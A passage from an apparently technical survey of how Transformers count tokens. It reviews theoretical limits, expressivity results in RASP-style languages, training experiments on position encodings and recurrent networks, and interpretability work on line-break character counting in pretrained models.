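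Let *R* be the greatest length of a token vector and *K* the most by which the network can magnify a difference. For a network with *L* layers and *H* heads per layer, they put $K=(HK_1K_2)^L$, where $K_1$ limits the value matrices and $K_2$ the feed-forward networks. Fitting *m* points into a ball of radius *R* in *d* dimensions forces some pair to within $2R/(m^{1/d}-1)$ of each other. At least one of the two answers is therefore wrong by

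$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\frac N2-\frac{K\,R}{m^{1/d}-1}.$$

For a fixed width, $m^{1/d}$ grows with the vocabulary, so the subtracted term shrinks and the guaranteed error approaches *N*/2. Yehudai and colleagues mistakenly write that $m^{1/d}$ approaches 1 as *m* increases. It approaches 1 as the width increases, and the subtracted term then becomes so large that the formula no longer guarantees any error.

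For exact counting, the error must be zero, and the formula then requires *KR* to be at least (*N*/2)($m^{1/d}$ − 1). The table gives this minimum for *N* = 100.

| Width *d* | Vocabulary *m* | $m^{1/d}$ | Smallest *KR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 1.19 | 9.5 |
| 16 | 512 | 1.48 | 24 |
| 64 | 512 | 1.10 | 5.1 |
| 768 | 50,000 | 1.01 | 0.7 |

These requirements are mild, since three layers with two heads each already give *K* = 8 when $K_1$ and $K_2$ are 1. At the size of GPT-2 small, the theorem rules out very little. It also shows no jump at *d* = *m*, where the histogram method stops working. The proof treats attention as uniform in both inputs, so it does not cover networks that separate the two tokens with very large query and key weights, as CountAttend can.

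The second task, Most Frequent Element, asks how often the most common token occurs. Yehudai and colleagues prove a limit for a single layer that does not depend on the size of the weights. They imagine two people who each hold a list of *n* yes-or-no answers and want to know whether any question has a yes on both lists. Each person writes their list as half of the input, using the same token for a yes on the same question and a unique filler token for every no. A token then occurs twice only if both lists have a yes on the same question. Finding out whether they do is known to take at least *n* bits of communication. Information passes between the halves only through the heads' outputs, which total about *d* × *h* × *p* bits for *h* heads with *p* bits per number, so this product must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of *m* and *n*.

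In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads returns 64 numbers, for a total of about 12,000 bits at 16 bits per number. This is well above the maximum input length of 1,024 tokens, so the limit does not restrict this model. The limit also does not apply to several layers, because the first layer can spread information over all the tokens.

For deeper networks, they prove that *K* must grow at least like $(\sqrt n/R)\,m^{1/d}$ and conclude that the weights must grow polynomially with the vocabulary. But the exponent is only 1/*d*, and the proof gives $m^{1/d}-1$ in place of $m^{1/d}$, which is close to ln(*m*)/*d* at practical widths. Doubling the vocabulary from 512 to 1,024 at a width of 64 raises the lower bound on *K* by about 12%.

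When *d* = *m*, one layer with ordinary weights can also solve Most Frequent Element by building a histogram and using a feed-forward network of width proportional to *m*² to find the largest entry.

### Training small models to count

Yehudai and colleagues trained small Transformers on Query Count with widths of 16, 32 and 64, inputs of 50, 100 and 200 tokens, and vocabularies of 16 to 512. They divided each model's average error by the expected count, because a token drawn from a larger vocabulary occurs less often. This relative error rose steadily with vocabulary size until it matched the error from always guessing the average count. Wider models reached that level only at larger vocabularies. Adding layers and heads at a width of 64 also delayed the rise in error but did not prevent it.

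The results fit the idea that crowded token vectors make counting harder, but a larger vocabulary also means fewer copies of each token per input and more token vectors to learn in the same 3,000 training steps.

The Most Frequent Element results point to a different obstacle. Models with three layers and three heads barely beat guessing on inputs of 50 tokens, even with a vocabulary of 16. Crowding cannot explain this at widths of 16 and above, where each vocabulary token can have its own dimension.

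In another test, Yehudai and colleagues trained models on 50-token inputs with a vocabulary of 32 and tested them on inputs of up to 400 tokens. Error rose sharply as soon as inputs exceeded 50 tokens. They describe the models as encoder-decoder Transformers in one place and as decoder-only Transformers with learned absolute encodings in another. If the models used learned encodings, every token past the 50th would receive an untrained position vector, so the failure may not come from counting itself.

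Models also failed on tokens that did not appear in training, because the vectors for those tokens were untrained. Replacing the learned token vectors with fixed random ones, or representing each token as a single number, fixed this.

### Four pretrained models

Yehudai and colleagues also tested Phi 3.5 Mini, Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The task was to count how often a given number occurred in a list of 5 to 30 numbers, drawn from a set of 2, 4 or 8 different numbers. The prompt required a single number as the answer, so the models could not write out any steps. Gemma and Llama got much worse as the lists grew. Qwen and Phi, whose training data contained more code, mathematics or synthetic reasoning problems, made much smaller errors, though these also grew with list length.

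Gemma 2 2B miscounted even when it wrote out its steps. In one answer, it wrote a short Python program, made up the program's output and answered 10 instead of 11. In another, it went through the list item by item but inserted a 2 that was not there, so it counted seven instead of six.

Yehudai and colleagues present these results as evidence for an architectural limit, but their theory concerns crowded token vectors, and vectors with thousands of entries can easily keep eight numbers apart. The lists are also too short for rounding to matter much. The difference between models of similar size suggests that training data matters a great deal, although each point is based on only ten random lists.

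### Languages that treat counting as a basic step

Some theoretical work describes Transformers with small programming languages in which counting looks easy. In RASP, the language of Weiss and colleagues, the `selector_width` operation returns how many tokens each token attends to. If each letter in "hello" attends to every occurrence of the same letter, including itself, the operation returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

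This single operation does not show the resources that CountAttend needs, because RASP lets the feed-forward networks compute any function. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) notes that implementing `selector_width` in a Transformer requires weights that grow linearly with input length. It therefore defines RASP-L, a stricter version that limits what a program may do with a count.

Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, designed C-RASP so that every program translates exactly into a Transformer with a causal mask and ordinary softmax attention. A program can count the earlier tokens that have some property, add and subtract counts, and compare them. For instance, it can check whether brackets are balanced by counting the opening and closing brackets up to each token. They are balanced if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are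 equal at the end.

The translation works because it never has to undo the average. A Transformer stores a count *C* at the *i*-th token as *C*/(*i* + 1), with the extra 1 for a start symbol. All counts at that token have the same denominator, so

$$C_1\le C_2\quad\text{exactly when}\quad \frac{C_1}{i+1}\le\frac{C_2}{i+1}.$$

Yang and Chiang also prove a converse, that C-RASP can simulate any Transformer with a causal mask, fixed precision and no position encoding. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) shows that C-RASP is exactly as expressive as Transformers that round to fixed precision everywhere except inside attention.

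C-RASP has no direct way to count "tokens like this one". A program that answers Query Count for any token would naturally keep a separate counter for each vocabulary entry, and the translation stores each counter in its own dimensions. This is the histogram method again, so it needs many dimensions when the vocabulary is large.

Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, go further and show that Transformers can also compare products of counts, even without a position encoding or a mask. Suppose a model has to check whether #a · #b is greater than 3 · #c, where # stands for the number of copies. An end marker occurs exactly once in every input, so #end = 1 and the condition becomes

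$$\#a\cdot\#b-3\cdot\#c\cdot\#\text{end}>0.$$

The model first averages over the input to get #a/*n* at every token, where *n* is the input length including the end marker. A feed-forward network keeps this value at each b and sets it to zero elsewhere. Averaging again gives (#a · #b)/*n*². The same steps give (#c · #end)/*n*². Both products have the denominator *n*², so their difference has the same sign as #a · #b − #c · #end, without any division.

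The method works for any combination of polynomial inequalities, but the differences it must detect become tiny. For inputs of 500 tokens, a difference of one between the two sides of an inequality becomes 0.000004. Sälzer and colleagues point out that the number of bits only has to grow with the logarithm of the length, but a fixed 16-bit format eventually has too few. They also prove that these Transformers cannot express parity when attention averages only over the highest-scoring tokens.

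They then trained small softmax models without position encodings to decide whether the number of b's in a string is at most the *k*-th power of the number of a's, for *k* from 1 to 5. Accuracy was at least 99% on strings of up to 500 letters, the lengths used in training, and at least 94% on strings of 501 to 1,000. These scores do not show that the models can tell neighbouring counts apart, because the task is a yes-or-no comparison and many strings may be far from the boundary between the two answers.

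### Solutions that training does not find

These positive results are consistent with the failures in training because a construction shows only that suitable weights exist, usually under exact arithmetic. Gradient descent may not find those weights, and rounding may make the answer wrong.

Chiang and Cholak trained Transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encoding as their parity construction, but the models did not learn parity under any of the settings they tried. To see why, they started from the exact solution and varied the one weight that computes *k*/*n*. Accuracy rose and fell rapidly as the weight moved away from its correct value of 1. If the string contains 500 ones, a weight of 1.002 moves the mark from index 500 to index 501 and reverses the answer, while a weight of 1.004 moves it to 502 and makes the answer correct again. Gradient descent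 follows the local slope of the error, which here gives almost no information about where the correct weight lies.

Majority, the task of deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, tolerates much larger errors than exact counting. In a random string of 1,000 bits, the shares of ones and zeros typically differ by about 0.03, some thirty times the 0.001 by which the share of ones changes when the count changes by one. A slightly wrong weight or a rounding error therefore changes the answer only when the string is nearly balanced.

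Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories, including C-RASP, with the performance of trained models. Predictions that a task was hard were correct much more often than predictions that a task was easy. They attribute this to the predictions of easiness being based on hand-built constructions that training may never find. Small Transformers learned the majority task, although it is hard according to theories that let each head attend to only one token. The best position encoding depended on the task.

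A theory can also predict failure correctly for the wrong reason. Several of the theories class parity as hard on the grounds that Transformers cannot express it. But the models that Altabaa and colleagues trained could not even fit their parity training data, which suggests a difficulty in training.

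## Counting experiments on small Transformers trained from scratch

Transformers with hand-built weights can count, but training may not find those weights. Chang and Bisk therefore trained Transformers only on counting, using models with one, two or four layers, and compared five position encodings on the same tasks.

The experiments tested whether a model can count inductively, a notion from research on how children learn numbers. Children first learn the words for one to five separately, then infer the general rule that if a number word refers to sets of *n* items, the next word refers to sets of *n* + 1. A model that counts inductively should need no examples of 51 items once it can count to 50 and knows that "51" follows "50".

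### Separating a new count from a new word and a new position

In the simplest task, the input is a row of identical tokens, and the model outputs the number of tokens so far at each position. Training rows have 50 tokens and test rows have 100, with accuracy measured only on tokens 51 to 100. The model's outputs are never fed back as input, so it cannot count by adding one to its previous output.

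Chang and Bisk numbered the tokens of each input from a random starting index, so that training updates every row of a learned position table that the test uses and the model cannot simply convert an index into a count. They also added the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 to the training data to introduce the number words above 50. The models that had learned to count to 50 recited this list perfectly, but no model counted correctly beyond 50. Reciting the list only requires predicting the next word, which a model can learn without connecting the words to quantities.

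Shifted starts make that connection by beginning each input with a number, such as 30, from which the model counts on. Training inputs contain at most 50 copies of the counted token, and the total never exceeds 100. In training, the model learns to answer "73" after, for example, a start of 30 and 43 copies. In the test, it may have to give the same answer after a start of 2 and 71 copies. The word and the positions are familiar from training, and only the count of 71 is new.

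In an easier version, the model learns to count a helper token up to 100 and another kind of token up to 50, and is then tested on counting the second kind beyond 50. It can pass without induction, as long as its ability to count doesn't depend on the kind of token.

Two further tasks use longer test inputs without requiring any counts that were absent from training. In modular counting, the model gives the running count modulo 10, so it needs only ten different answers. In selective counting, the input mixes up to ten kinds of token, and at each token the model must output how many tokens of that kind have appeared so far. No kind appears more than ten times, even in the longer test inputs.

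The table gives the percentage accuracy of four-layer models on sequences longer than those in training. The first number is the best of five training runs, and the number in brackets is the median. The scalar encoding stores the index as one entry of the token's vector.

| Task | NoPE | Sinusoidal | Learned absolute | RoPE | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
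| Helper token | 100 (100) | 72 (60) | 69 (68) | 100 (100) | 100 (66) |
| Shifted start | 46 (39) | 49 (37) | 52 (27) | 99 (97) | 84 (31) |
| Modular | 12 (12) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 12 (12) | 12 (10) |
| Selective | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 53 (48) | 98 (95) |
| Selective and modular | 92 (91) | 98 (70) | 97 (95) | 40 (39) | 55 (50) |

Even the medians are somewhat inflated, because Chang and Bisk report each run's results from the checkpoint with the highest test score.

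### Modular counting depends on the index

NoPE and RoPE fail at modular counting even within the training length, because they cannot distinguish identical tokens and so give the same answer at every position. That answer is right for about one token in ten. On plain counting up to 50, it is right for about one token in 50, which matches the 2% that both schemes scored.

Chang and Bisk tested this explanation by training one-layer models to mark the first token in a row of identical tokens. Models with sinusoidal, learned or scalar encodings always marked it correctly, even with vectors of only four numbers and in rows of 128 tokens after training on rows of 50. Models with NoPE or RoPE never marked it correctly.

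The first token matters because of the random starting index. If $p_1$ is the index of the first token and $p_i$ that of the current one, the answer is

$$(p_i-p_1+1)\bmod 10.$$

(Chang and Bisk's own formula subtracts the indices in the opposite order, which would count down.) The answer depends only on the last digits of the two indices, and all 100 combinations of last digits occur in training, so a longer input contains nothing new for a model that has learned the last digit of every index. The internal vectors of two-layer models are consistent with this explanation. With sinusoidal or learned encodings, they form ten groups by the last digit of the index, while the scalar encoding produces no such groups. Chang and Bisk did not alter the groups to test whether the answers changed, so the evidence is only correlational.

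The learned table succeeds only because of the random starting indices. *Rational Transductors* (2026), which proposes an alternative architecture, trained a two-layer Transformer with a learned table to count modulo 5 on inputs of exactly 40 tokens. The model failed on longer inputs because the table's rows past the 40th still had their random initial values.

A start token solves the problem of identical vectors for NoPE and RoPE, and both then reach 100% within the training length. On longer sequences, NoPE remains at about 10%, while RoPE reaches 28% to 42%, depending on the number of layers. RoPE's usual frequencies are a likely reason for its errors there. A pair of dimensions that repeats every ten tokens would have to turn by 0.628 radians per token. In Chang and Bisk's models, with the usual constant of 10,000, the closest pair turns by 0.649 radians, so after 100 tokens it is a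 third of a turn off. Sinusoidal codes have similar frequencies, but the random starting indices let the model learn the last digit of each index separately. RoPE gives the model only distances, and distances above 50 never occur in training.

Further experiments by Jerad and colleagues support this explanation. They trained classifiers on strings of up to 40 letters to recognize two patterns, an even number of *a*'s and repetitions of "ab", and tested them on strings of 41 to 500 letters. With RoPE frequencies matched to the period of the pattern, the best model made no errors at any length up to 500. The usual frequencies never produced a perfect model, whatever constant replaced 10,000.

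Sinusoidal codes with the matching period should in theory work equally well, but the trained models learned neither pattern. Jerad and colleagues suggest that later layers overwrite a position signal more easily in the residual stream than in the attention scores. Chang and Bisk's sinusoidal models counted modulo 10 perfectly, so this can't be a general obstacle. Those models also received a correct answer at every token during training, whereas a classifier learns from one label per string.

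### Selective counting works best without position

To count how many times a token appears, a Transformer has to ignore where the copies are. NoPE adds no position encoding that the model would have to ignore, and with two layers it scores 94% on inputs beyond the training length, compared with 33% for sinusoidal and 14% for learned encodings. Sinusoidal and learned encodings need four layers to reach 100%.

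Chang and Bisk propose that the models identify the first token and then attend by content alone. This gives them the averages 1/*n* and *k*/*n*, from which a network can recover the count *k*. In a varied input, the causal mask is enough to identify the first token, because that token attends only to itself while every later token's vector becomes a mixture. A one-layer NoPE model with a single head found the first token every time with the mask, but only 4% of the time without it.

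Providing a start token made the task easier for one-layer models, as expected if this account is right. Their accuracy on longer inputs rose from 9% to 99.5% for NoPE, from 11% to 99% for learned encodings and from 69% to 98% for sinusoidal ones. RoPE improved only from 30% to 68%, and with two layers its accuracy fell from 49% to 41%. Its main difficulty must therefore be the second step, attending by content alone.

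Chang and Bisk measured how much the attention score between two given kinds of token varies with the tokens' positions. The variation was largest for RoPE and smallest for learned encodings. They attribute RoPE's larger variation to a built-in preference for nearby tokens that the models can't unlearn. But RoPE does not force a head to be sensitive to position, since the head can match content using the coordinate pairs that rotate slowly, as Gemma 7B mostly does. Each head in their models has 64 coordinate pairs, and with the usual RoPE constant, a quarter of them rotate by at most 0.1 radians over 100 tokens. Training must therefore have failed to find this solution.

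### Counting by comparison and counting by inventory

In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) found two ways a small model can count copies of a token. They trained one-layer models on the histogram task, in which the model outputs, for each token, how often it occurs in the whole input. For A B D D B B, the right outputs are 1 3 2 2 3 3. The models had no position encoding or causal mask, because shuffling the input only shuffles the answers.

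Relation-based counting works much like Yehudai and colleagues' CountAttend method, except that a start token serves as the fixed reference. If the start token and each copy of the current token get the same attention score, and all other tokens get a much lower one, the start token's weight is 1/2 when the current token occurs once and 1/4 when it occurs three times. The feed-forward network needs only this weight to determine the count, so a single hidden unit is enough for any vocabulary size.

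Inventory-based counting is a form of the histogram method. Attention only mixes the tokens together, and the feed-forward network memorizes the whole vocabulary, which requires a hidden unit for every entry.

Without a start token, models with softmax attention cannot use the comparison method, because softmax averages the tokens, which leaves any component they all share unchanged. With a 32-token vocabulary and ten-token inputs, these models came close to 100% accuracy only when the vector width and the number of hidden units were both at least about 32. With a start token, a model with two hidden units reached 99.9%. Without softmax, a single hidden unit was enough even with no start token, which confirms that the normalization causes the difficulty.

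Behrens and colleagues also found that, in the trained model with two hidden units, the start token's attention weight tracked the count. When they fed the feed-forward network artificial mixtures of tokens, its answer depended on the start token's share and hardly at all on which other tokens were present. The model did not exactly match the hand-built design, since it attended more to tokens that differed from the current one than to matching ones.

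Softmax has an advantage when vectors have too few dimensions to keep all tokens perpendicular, because large attention scores can suppress the overlaps, as in CountAttend. In Behrens and colleagues' construction, eight dimensions are enough for 32 tokens. On inputs of 30 tokens, the trained models did worse with the same amount of training, even at sizes where a solution exists.

### Counting inside marked regions

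Counting copies of a symbol across a whole input requires no order information, but counting only within certain boundaries does. In *Contextual Counting*, Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024) trained models to count the ones in each of four regions marked by square brackets in a string of 512 symbols. For example, in "[ 0 ] [ 1 0 1 ] 0 [ 1 ] 1 [ ] 0", the answers are 0, 2, 1 and 0. An encoder with one layer and one head reads the string, and a decoder of the same size gives the count for each region.

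The best models used a causal mask and no position encoding. In the encoder, each one attends only to the brackets before it. Inside the *r*-th region there have been *r* opening and *r* − 1 closing brackets, so the share of opening brackets is

$$\frac{r}{2r-1},$$

or 1, 2/3, 3/5 and 4/7 for the first four regions. Between regions the two kinds of bracket balance and the share is 1/2. Each one thereby marks itself with its region, and the decoder can attend to the ones with the right mark. It also attends to a start token, whose constant contribution gives the model something to measure the ones against. The models came close to 100% accuracy, though their answers became less certain as the count increased.

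Some models that did well on the training distribution used something else as the constant. One used the closing brackets, and failed when the input had three regions instead of four. Others used the zeros, whose number is roughly half the input length, and failed when Golkar and colleagues shortened the input to 300 symbols. Both failures were caused by the model's reliance on a quantity that never changed during training, not by the position encoding.

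Position encodings affected which solutions training found. Models with a learned table attended more to certain positions, although no position was special, and were much less accurate than the best NoPE models. ALiBi improved as its distance penalty shrank, because a smaller penalty makes it more like NoPE. Training found good solutions more often with RoPE than with NoPE. The best RoPE models used the slow rotations and worked just like the best NoPE model, so RoPE models can learn to ignore position, at least on this task. This weakens Chang and Bisk's explanation that RoPE's preference for nearby tokens is hard to escape. However, the two studies used different architectures, and Golkar and colleagues did only three training runs per setting.

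Models without a causal mask failed. Without the mask, a NoPE model is bound to fail because it cannot distinguish ones inside a pair of brackets from ones outside it. Golkar and colleagues argue that RoPE and ALiBi without a mask cannot distinguish a token before the current one from a token the same distance after it. This is true of ALiBi, whose penalty is symmetric, but not of RoPE, whose rotations have a direction.

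Altabaa and colleagues trained models with nine position encodings and three sizes on a related task, tracking bracket nesting of unlimited depth, which requires comparing the number of opening and closing brackets. After training on inputs of size 8 to 32, only one of the 27 combinations still worked at 256, and only in one of five runs. It was again NoPE with a start token, in the medium-sized model. Other encodings did best on other tasks, such as sinusoidal codes for looking up an item in a list by its index. This agrees with Chang and Bisk's finding that no scheme is best for every kind of counting.

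The two studies are harder to reconcile on modular counting of selected tokens. Chang and Bisk's models counted each kind of token modulo 4 with up to 98% accuracy on longer inputs, while Altabaa and colleagues' models could not learn parity, the count of ones modulo 2, even for eight bits. The difference may be due to the amount of feedback in training, since Chang and Bisk's models received the correct running count at every token. Altabaa and colleagues found that their models could learn a graph task they had previously failed when training gave an answer for every item in the input.

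### Counts that never occurred in training

Inputs with shifted starting positions are the real test of inductive counting, and only four-layer RoPE models come close to passing it. With absolute encodings, the model must subtract the index of the first token from the current one. Random starting indices train every position vector, but no training input contains two tokens more than 50 places apart. On longer inputs, the model must therefore subtract indices whose difference is larger than any in training. This does not matter for modular counting, which depends only on the last digits.

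RoPE does not require this subtraction. A head can single out the start number because its content differs from that of the tokens to be counted. The head's score for the start number depends directly on its distance, which equals the count. This could explain RoPE's 99%, but Chang and Bisk did not trace what the model computes, and they know of no mechanism that would work at every length.

The success is also limited to short extrapolation:

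| Training length | Test length | Accuracy beyond the training length |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 84% |
| 50 | 100 | 99% |
| 25 | 100 | 31% |
| 50 | 200 | 22% |
| 25 | 200 | 11% |

The model can count correctly at twice the training length, but it is usually wrong at four times that length. A signal that changes smoothly with distance would produce this pattern, since a model can extend a smooth curve a little past its training data before the errors add up.

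A simpler model shows how quickly a smooth signal can go wrong. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, analysed a single attention layer that counts spaces in a text and has no position encoding or feed-forward network. Softmax attention gives the *n* spaces a combined weight of *n*/(*n* + γ), where γ is the weight of an end marker relative to one space. The output layer multiplies this by γ, so that in a text consisting only of spaces the prediction is

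$$\hat y=\frac{\gamma\,n}{n+\gamma}.$$

This is always slightly too low. Rounding gives the right answer for all counts up to 50 only if the error stays under one half, which requires γ to exceed 4,950. With γ = 5,000, the model is right about every count up to 50 but wrong about 51. It predicts 49.5 for 50 spaces and 50.485 for 51 spaces, and both round to 50. For 100 spaces, its prediction rounds to 98.

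Shaffy and colleagues prove that, for a fixed vector width, the weights in such a model must grow in proportion to the maximum length. If the model applies layer normalization with a learned scale after attention, the weights need to grow only as the ¾ power of the length. Attention without a softmax counts exactly with weights that do not depend on length.

Chang and Bisk's models choose among number words, which avoids the need for large weights but requires a separate output vector for every count. Shaffy and colleagues show that, in their constructions, this approach makes the margin between neighbouring counts shrink as the range grows. Training models with normalization after attention confirmed both patterns. The weights grew with the length when the output was a single number, but when the model chose among classes, they stayed bounded and the margins collapsed.

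### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network can count by adding one to its state at each token. Chang and Bisk trained five recurrent networks on the same tasks. The plain RNN and the LSTM (a 1997 design with gates that control what the state keeps) are traditional. S4, Mamba and RWKV-v6 are newer designs that restrict how the state can change so that training can process all tokens in parallel. The table gives the best out-of-range accuracy with four layers, in percent.

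| Task | RNN | LSTM | S4 | Mamba | RWKV-v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper token | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77 | 100 |
| Shifted start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 94 |
| Modular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 17 | 13 |
| Selective | 85 | 100 | 73 | 97 | 100 |
| Selective and modular | 100 | 100 | 38 | 60 | 57 |

The LSTM scored 100% on every task, even with one layer and in the median run. Mamba was much less reliable on shifted starts, with a median of 52%.

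Shifted starts are easier for a recurrent network than they look, because its state can hold the running total instead of the number of tokens read. The start number sets the state, and each token adds one. Every total up to 100 occurs in training, so counting 71 tokens from a start of 2 uses only states that occurred in training. A Transformer has no such state and must compute the number of tokens separately, and no training example had a count of 71.

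Chang and Bisk suspect that the newer networks do worse because their state updates leave out the nonlinear step of an RNN. This can't be the whole explanation, since S4 also leaves it out and still counts modulo 10 perfectly. S4 multiplies its state by a matrix that can rotate it back to the same point every ten tokens, while RWKV multiplies its history by a decay factor that can only shrink it. This difference would explain RWKV's 13% on modular counting, but Chang and Bisk did not test it.

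The comparison somewhat favors the recurrent networks, because Chang and Bisk searched over learning rates, widths and other settings for each of them but describe only one configuration for the Transformers. A wider search might have raised some of the Transformer scores, but it probably would not have closed the whole gap to a one-layer LSTM that never made a mistake.

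## How pretrained language models count characters, words and items

The small Transformers in the counting experiments were trained only to count, while a pretrained language model has to learn counting from ordinary text. Counting is useful for predicting some of that text. Emails, source code and court judgments often have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts their next token must also predict where each line ends. To do this, it has to work out how many characters the line has so far, how wide the document's lines are and whether the next word still fits.

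Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to predict line breaks. Anthropic has not published the position encoding of this small model. The researchers rewrapped a collection of prose to fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters, breaking each line at the last word boundary that fit. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

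One of their prompts has lines of up to 50 characters. The current line reaches 42 characters at the word "called", which leaves 8. The likely next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the correct next token is a line break. The model gives it a probability of 0.79.

### From tokens to characters

Each token's embedding contains information about how many characters the token has. Five attention heads in the first layer combine this information into an initial estimate of the line's length, using the last line break as an anchor.

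For the first *s* tokens of a line, a head attends only to the line break. It then spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum of *r*, until the line break is out of range. A token has about four characters on average, so the head's output corresponds to a count of about

$$4s\ \text{ with all attention on the line break,}\qquad 4(s+r)\ \text{ with none on it.}$$

For one head, *s* is about 4 and *r* about 8, so its estimate rises from about 16 characters to about 48 as the line grows. The head also corrects for token length, raising the estimate if the tokens in its range are longer than average and lowering it if they are shorter. The other heads have different values of *s*, so they cover different parts of the line.

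The sum of the five outputs predicts the true count with an R² of 0.93, meaning it explains 93% of the variation in the true count. Heads in the second layer do a similar computation but can also use the first estimate. Eleven heads from the two layers together reach an R² of 0.97.

### Why the count lies on a curve

To see how the model stores the count, Gurnee and colleagues averaged its internal vectors at each value from 1 to 150. The averages trace a twisting curve, and six directions account for 95% of the variation among them. In the first three directions, the curve resembles a helix, as does the curve of GPT-2's learned position vectors.

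The model could instead store the count as a single number that grows by a fixed step per character. But that step must be larger than the noise in the vector, and 150 steps must fit within the length that a vector can reasonably have. If that length is *R*, a straight line from −*R* to *R* leaves 2*R*/149, or 0.013*R*, between neighbouring counts. Six dimensions contain three separate planes. A curve of the same length *R* that makes about one, two and three turns in these planes has a spacing of

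$$\frac{2\pi R}{150}\sqrt{\frac{1^2+2^2+3^2}{3}}\approx 0.09R,$$

which is almost seven times as wide. A line could match this only with vectors almost seven times as long, and layer normalization would undo most of that advantage, as it would for a straight-line position table.

The curve's drawback is that distant counts interfere with each other. In this example, the similarity of two counts falls to −0.44 when they are 30 apart, then rises back to 0 at 50 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of rebound in Claude 3.5 Haiku and call it ringing. They show that it arises when many distinct values have to share a few dimensions.

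### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the line width in the vectors of the line breaks, on a curve similar to the one for the character count. Attention heads called boundary heads compare the two. If the model stored each as a single number, the attention score for a count *i* and a width *k* would be proportional to *i* × *k*. The product is 2,500 at the end of a 50-character line and 4,000 at character 40 of a 100-character line, so the head would respond more strongly with 60 characters left than at the boundary.

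With curved codes, the query and key matrices can rotate one curve against the other. In a plane where the code turns by ω per character, the score is then proportional to

$$\cos\big((k-i-\varepsilon)\,\omega\big),$$

which peaks when ε characters remain, whatever the line width. The single-number code would still allow another method, in which a head copies the width to the current token and a later layer subtracts the count from it. The need for rotation therefore explains why this model's method requires a curve, while the limit on resolution applies to any method.

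The model uses sets of about three boundary heads with different values of ε, because a single head can give nearly the same output for different numbers of remaining characters. In one set, the first head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, but it is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs separates all these counts about evenly.

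The model's late layers represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the predicted next word in nearly perpendicular directions. A single flat boundary can therefore separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

### How precise the character count is

A linear probe on the vectors after an early layer predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. This sounds almost exact, but the counts range up to 150. If they were spread evenly, their standard deviation would be 43 characters, and the unexplained 1.5% of the variance would amount to a typical error of

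$$43.3\times\sqrt{0.015}\approx 5.3\ \text{characters}.$$

Small counts are more common in text with many different line widths, which brings the figure closer to four. Separate probes trained to choose among the 150 possible counts had a typical error of 5 characters. Both results therefore imply a precision of about one token's length. The count also gets less precise further along the line, because the model's internal features for character position respond to wider ranges at higher counts.

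An error of five characters does no harm in the middle of a line, where any ordinary word fits. It matters near the end, where the boundary heads spread out the values that determine whether the next word fits. The representation of the count also becomes sharper over the first few layers. In the "aluminum" example, the word is only two characters too long to fit, and the model still favours the line break.

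Gurnee and colleagues also tested the final decision on real data, using the flat boundary they had derived from average vectors. It had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a position where a line break belongs scores higher than one where it doesn't 91% of the time. The AUC doesn't measure the model's own accuracy. The boundary uses only three dimensions, and some of the errors come from wrong guesses about the next word.

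Interventions show that the model uses these codes. Deleting the six count directions increases the prediction error substantially only where the next token is a line break. Replacing the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt with the average vector for a different count changes whether the model breaks the line.

The method can also fail when the text contains certain character strings. In listings of code changes, "@@" marks a place where the line count should restart, and some of the counting heads attend to it. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length made these heads attend to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted the break reliably. Of 180 two-character strings tested, most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters,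 such as ">>" and "||".

A mechanism that added up characters exactly would not make this mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku makes a good estimate from token counts and average lengths, then refines it where the model has to decide whether to break the line. The study doesn't report the refined estimate's error near the line's end, so it's unclear how close to exact it is there.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay et al., 2026) found a similar helix in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama uses RoPE, so the model must have built the helix itself. This helix is less precise than Claude's. The best linear probe had an R² of 0.86 on counts from 20 to 150, an error of about 14 characters. For widths up to 300, the model's line breaks missed the target by 13.5 characters on average.

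Todd and colleagues then trained small additions to the model's weights in two ways. Ordinary training on where to break lines reduced the average error to 4.6 characters. Training that only moved the internal vectors towards a perfect helix, without feedback on the output, reduced it to 7.3. The second model fitted the helix much better (R² of 0.93 against 0.73) but broke lines less accurately. Copying the improved helix from either model into the original one barely reduced the error, to 12.9.

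The character count is therefore not the only source of error. The original model's errors were largest, at 32.9 characters, when the text contained only one to three earlier lines, which suggests that it also has trouble inferring the line width from so few lines.

### Which word in the sentence

Models can also track position in units larger than tokens. Neel Nanda's *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, a blog post about a few hours of experiments, tests this in GPT-2 small. Each prompt had a fixed opening of about 19 tokens followed by seven random words, each one to three tokens long. A probe used the vector of each word's last token, taken from an early layer, to predict the word's place among the seven.

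The probe was accurate for the first few words. It distinguished a second word from a third even when both ended at the same token index, so it was not relying only on GPT-2's learned position embeddings. It was much less accurate for later words, though still better than chance.

Nanda suggests that a head might count from an anchor, such as a full stop. In his example, the full stop gets a score of 3, each token that begins a word gets a score of 1, and all other tokens are excluded. After *n* words, the share of attention on the words is

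$$\frac{n\,e^{1}}{e^{3}+n\,e^{1}}=\frac{n}{n+7.4}.$$

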